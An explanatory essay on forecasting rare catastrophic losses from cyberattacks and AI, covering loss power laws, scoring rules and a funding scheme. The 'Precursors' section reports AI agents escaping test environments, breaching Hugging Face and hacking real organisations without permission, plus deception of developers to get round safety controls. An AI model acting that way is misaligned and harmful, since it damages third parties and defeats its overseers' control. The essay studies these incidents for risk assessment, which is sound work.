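Fraud losses are measured in dollars, and the FBI's 2025 figures are its first to count AI-related complaints. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 such complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. The FBI thinks the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The largest 5% of complaints would number about 1,100, enough to forecast severity above a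 threshold if the FBI released the individual losses. But such a forecast would cover frauds on individuals, and one year of data can't show a trend.

### A severity forecast for cyber losses

Cyberattacks and software failures offer a better scale, because insurers record their costs and the largest run to billions of dollars. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate how often the worst ones happen. An earlier dataset listed 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, too few to fit a curve, so they used Google's Gemini model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found more than 150 smaller events that had each hit at least two organisations.

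The claims don't include the full economic loss, so Henderson and colleagues ranked events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available from each year. The four known catastrophes of those years all ranked in the top ten. Event sizes fitted a power law in which an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. The table shows the results if MOVEit, a mass data theft in 2023 and the largest event in the claims, cost $2 billion.

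| Size relative to MOVEit | Implied loss | Average wait | Standard deviation of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years |

The last column comes from refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the events. At $200 billion the standard deviation is three times the average, so the data barely constrain the estimate. Two curves with lighter tails fitted about as well as the power law, but Henderson and colleagues chose the power law because they wanted a worst case. Its tail exponent is 0.74, which in Taleb's formula makes the average loss infinite, so the curve must fall faster above some size. A severity forecast can help show which curve is right only at sizes where events happen. Losses above about $1 billion have occurred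 roughly 0.8 times a year, but there will be too few $200 billion losses to choose between the curves at that size.

None of these data isolate AI's contribution. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) used 10,037 public cyber incidents to check that its categories of loss matched real ones, but did not use them to estimate how often AI agents would cause insurance claims. A funder can avoid disputes over cause by asking forecasters to predict the total loss from cyber events, whether or not AI was involved. If AI makes attacks worse, the total will rise. A separate yes/no question can cover whether AI contributed to the largest event.

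### Precursors that began in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its closed test environment and posted to GitHub. A day later it said that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). At the end of the month Anthropic said that its models had left a test and hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes further cases made public on a single day in August.

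One of these cases includes the total number of runs, which makes it far more useful for forecasting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and the institute counted 19 such actions. That is a rate of 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. The rate may not apply to any other task. A laboratory could repeat such a test every quarter in a sealed copy of the internet and ask forecasters to predict the number of runs with unsanctioned action. The count would fall between 0 and 122, which suits a threshold-weighted score.

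Whether some of these cases count would depend on how the question is worded. As Stokel-Walker points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the British agents didn't break out of anything, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. For that case, "Will an AI agent escape a test environment?" would resolve as No, and "Will an AI agent attack a real organisation without permission?" would resolve as Yes.

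A question about an incident inside a company also can't resolve correctly if the company doesn't disclose the incident. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. According to the National Law Review, these include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls. These incidents are close to the precursors a funder would want to ask about. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack. But Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, describes a confidential process, so forecasting questions could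 rely only on whatever totals the state publishes.

The law also provides a public definition of catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Cyber events caused losses of at least $1 billion four times between 2020 and 2024, so a loss of that size works better as an early step than as the final one.

### A ladder of conditional probabilities

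Precursors help a funder estimate a catastrophe's chance only if something connects them. One way to do that is to multiply conditional probabilities along a path. Suppose a funder is worried about runaway AI attacks over the next year, and forecasters agree on these figures:

- There is a 20% chance that an AI agent acting without permission breaks into at least 100 organisations.
- If that happens, there is a 10% chance that the attack causes losses above $10 billion.
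- If the losses are that large, there is a 5% chance that more than a million people die.

The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. This covers only one path, so if an engineered disease could also kill a million people, its chance would add to this total.

Questions about the later steps are conditional, and the funder cancels them if the earlier step doesn't happen. Forecasters still have an incentive to report honestly, because their reports don't affect whether the condition is met. But cancelling leaves fewer questions to score at every step. Suppose the funder could ask about the first step 300 times, by varying the company, the month and the type of attack, and that the outcomes were independent and matched the forecasts as closely as possible.

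| Step | Forecast | Questions that settle | Events | True probabilities still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 organisations breached | 20% | 300 | 60 | 16% to 25% |
| Losses above $10 billion | 10% | 60 | 6 | 5% to 20% |
| A million deaths | 5% | 6 | 0 | 0% to 39% |

The first step can be tested well, the second roughly and the third hardly at all. Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that 60 huge break-ins and six $10 billion disasters occur. A real funder would have to use smaller versions of each step and hope that they behave like the large ones.

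A tenfold error in the last step makes the final probability wrong by a factor of ten. If the true figure is 0.5% instead of 5%, the chance of the catastrophe is 0.01% instead of 0.1%. The chance that six disasters would each kill fewer than a million people is 97% if 0.5% is right and 74% if 5% is right. Someone who began with even odds between the two figures would therefore move only to about 57 to 43 in favour of 0.5% after seeing six such disasters.

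Splitting the question doesn't raise the reward for getting the last step right. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0.5% when the truth is 5% has an expected penalty of 0.071 if the question about that step settles. It settles only 2% of the time, so the overall expected penalty is 0.0014. A forecaster who answers the whole question at once, and says 0.01% when the truth is 0.1%, has the same expected penalty. Splitting does help people think, because 5% is easier to judge than 0.1%.

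Early steps can also fail to show which side of a disagreement is right. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about extinction. Morris concludes that at least some of those questions were poor predictors, since their outcomes couldn't show which group was right. The ladder would have the same problem if everyone accepted the 20% and 10% and disagreed only about the 5%. A useful precursor is one whose result would shift the two sides' forecasts by different amounts, such as whether defenders can shut down an escaped agent within a day.

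Adding severity levels near the top of the scale makes the reasoning more explicit but no easier to test. A reader of Morris's post noted that the tournament asked about the death of 10% of humanity and about fewer than 5,000 survivors, which means losing 99.99994% of the population, with nothing in between. The reader suspected that many forecasters answering the second question were really estimating the chance of losing 99% or 99.99%, and suggested asking about those levels too.

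### Whether past tails can hold

AI changes so fast that a tail fitted to past losses may be wrong by the time anyone uses it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, reports signs that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest loss from a single incident is rising. If so, a curve fitted to past data would overstate how often incidents happen and understate how bad they can be.

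Even the cyber losses, which have a 30-year record, have not followed one pattern. About 82% of the total came between 1998 and 2004. Henderson and colleagues' curve, fitted to 2020–2024, implies one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the record contains nine such events in about that time. Henderson and colleagues attribute the gap to the early cluster and to the loose link between victims and losses, but a funder could equally conclude that five years of claims are a poor guide to a 30-year period.

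Short-term questions, asked again every few months, can track such changes. Suppose the chance of one kind of precursor triples from 2% to 6% per question. On average, about 110 independent questions would be needed for the results to favour the new rate over the old one by 20 to 1. A funder who settles 75 questions a quarter would typically have that evidence in four or five months, and forecasters who saw the change coming would already have earned money from it. If the chance triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, the same test takes about 2,300 questions. So the reply works for precursors, where the change might show first. For the catastrophe itself, the funder still has to assume that the later steps haven't changed.

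### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasting 20 loss thresholds in ten industries for each of 12 months takes 2,400 probabilities, which is more than most human panels would sit through but easy for an AI system. A test that needs 300 questions to catch a threefold error at a probability of 1% needs about 3,000 at 0.1%, which an AI system could realistically answer. However, somebody still has to write and settle 3,000 independent questions. One model's mistakes also tend to be correlated, because a model that underestimates how fast AI agents improve will be too low on every question about them.

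There is little evidence about how accurate AI systems are at such small probabilities. Maresca's simulated AI traders faced no probabilities below 5%, and even there their errors were far larger than a risk of 0.1%. As with the neural networks that forecast the wind, a language model's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy at small probabilities. Tests must also use events that happen after a model's training ends, since the model may otherwise remember the answer.

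Money doesn't motivate a model as it does a person, but developers can instead train a model on the weighted score or use it to choose between models. As with the wind models, they should combine it with the ordinary score.

AI systems may currently be more useful for building the record than for forecasting from it. Henderson and colleagues checked 600 of Gemini's labels by hand and found four mistakes, all among the 300 claims that Gemini had linked to a larger event.

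### A scheme for $1 million

Suppose a funder has $1 million for one year and hires ten forecasters. Each gets a fee of $25,000, then gains or loses money according to how her score compares with that of a published benchmark forecast. Her report can't affect the benchmark's score, so a proper scoring rule remains proper when the two scores are compared. She can't lose more than her fee, which slightly weakens the penalty for dismissing a disaster that then happens.

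| Part | Expected cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for ten forecasters | $250,000 | Participation, and cover for losses |
| 20 severity forecasts | $150,000 | Better estimates of losses in a bad year |
| 300 precursor questions | $290,000 | Research on the early steps, and a test of who is skilled |
| The last step of the ladder | $60,000 | A considered opinion |
| Writing and settling questions | $100,000 | Clear outcomes |
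| Reserve | $150,000 | Cover for a year in which forecasters earn more than expected |

**Severity forecasts.** Each forecaster predicts, on a logarithmic scale, the largest cyber loss in each of five industries for each of four quarters. The benchmark is a power law fitted to past claims. The score is the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted version. The threshold is a loss that the industry exceeds in about one quarter in five. One point is worth $3,500.

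If the benchmark is ten percentage points too high throughout the first tenfold range above the threshold, a forecaster who corrects it gains about $735 per forecast, or $14,700 over the year. If the benchmark assigns a probability of 1% instead of 0.1% to losses in some higher tenfold range, correcting it earns her about $6. The payments therefore reward accuracy about large losses but provide little incentive for accuracy about unprecedented ones.

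**Precursor questions** settle within three months, and most concern events with a 1% to 20% chance of happening. The funder uses the logarithmic rule, treats reports below 0.5% as 0.5% and those above 20% as 20%, and pays $5,000 per point. Suppose the benchmark is 5% and a forecaster's research moves her belief to either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. If she reports 9%, she gains $2,939 if the event happens and loses $215 if it doesn't. If she reports 1%, she loses $8,047 if it happens and gains $206 if it doesn't. On average the research earns her about $96 per question.

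Under this rule her report can change her pay after an event by at most $18,400. A Brier score with the same limit would pay about $30 for the same research. The Brier score is a special case of squared error, so Taggart's method of splitting squared error also works for it. If the funder keeps only the part for cut-offs below 20% and scales it to the same limit, the research earns her $82. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dropping the irrelevant cut-offs of 20% and above, and the logarithm adds a little more.

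A forecaster who did such research on all 300 questions would expect to gain about $29,000, and luck would give that gain a standard deviation of about $15,000. If the questions were independent, she would have about a 97% chance of finishing ahead of someone who only copied the benchmark. Only this part of the scheme can reliably identify skill within a year. The copier would still collect a $25,000 fee without doing any research, but the funder would have good reason not to renew the contract.

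The funder should choose questions on which optimists and pessimists disagree, or whose answers would change their minds by different amounts. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters' skill at predicting one another's judgements could also be used here to measure how informative people find each question.

The funder splits the ten forecasters into two teams and uses reciprocal scoring for the final question, the chance of a million deaths given a $10 billion attack. Each forecaster receives $6,000 minus $3,000 for every factor of ten by which she misses the other team's median. Both teams could be wrong even if they agree closely.

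At the end of the year, the funder would have a tested estimate for the first step and at most a rough check on the second. The 5% estimate for the last step would remain unscored. If the teams agreed on that figure, the funder would put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.1%. The true chance could still be 0.01% or 1%, and the forecasters would have earned the same amounts in either case unless a disaster had tested the last step.
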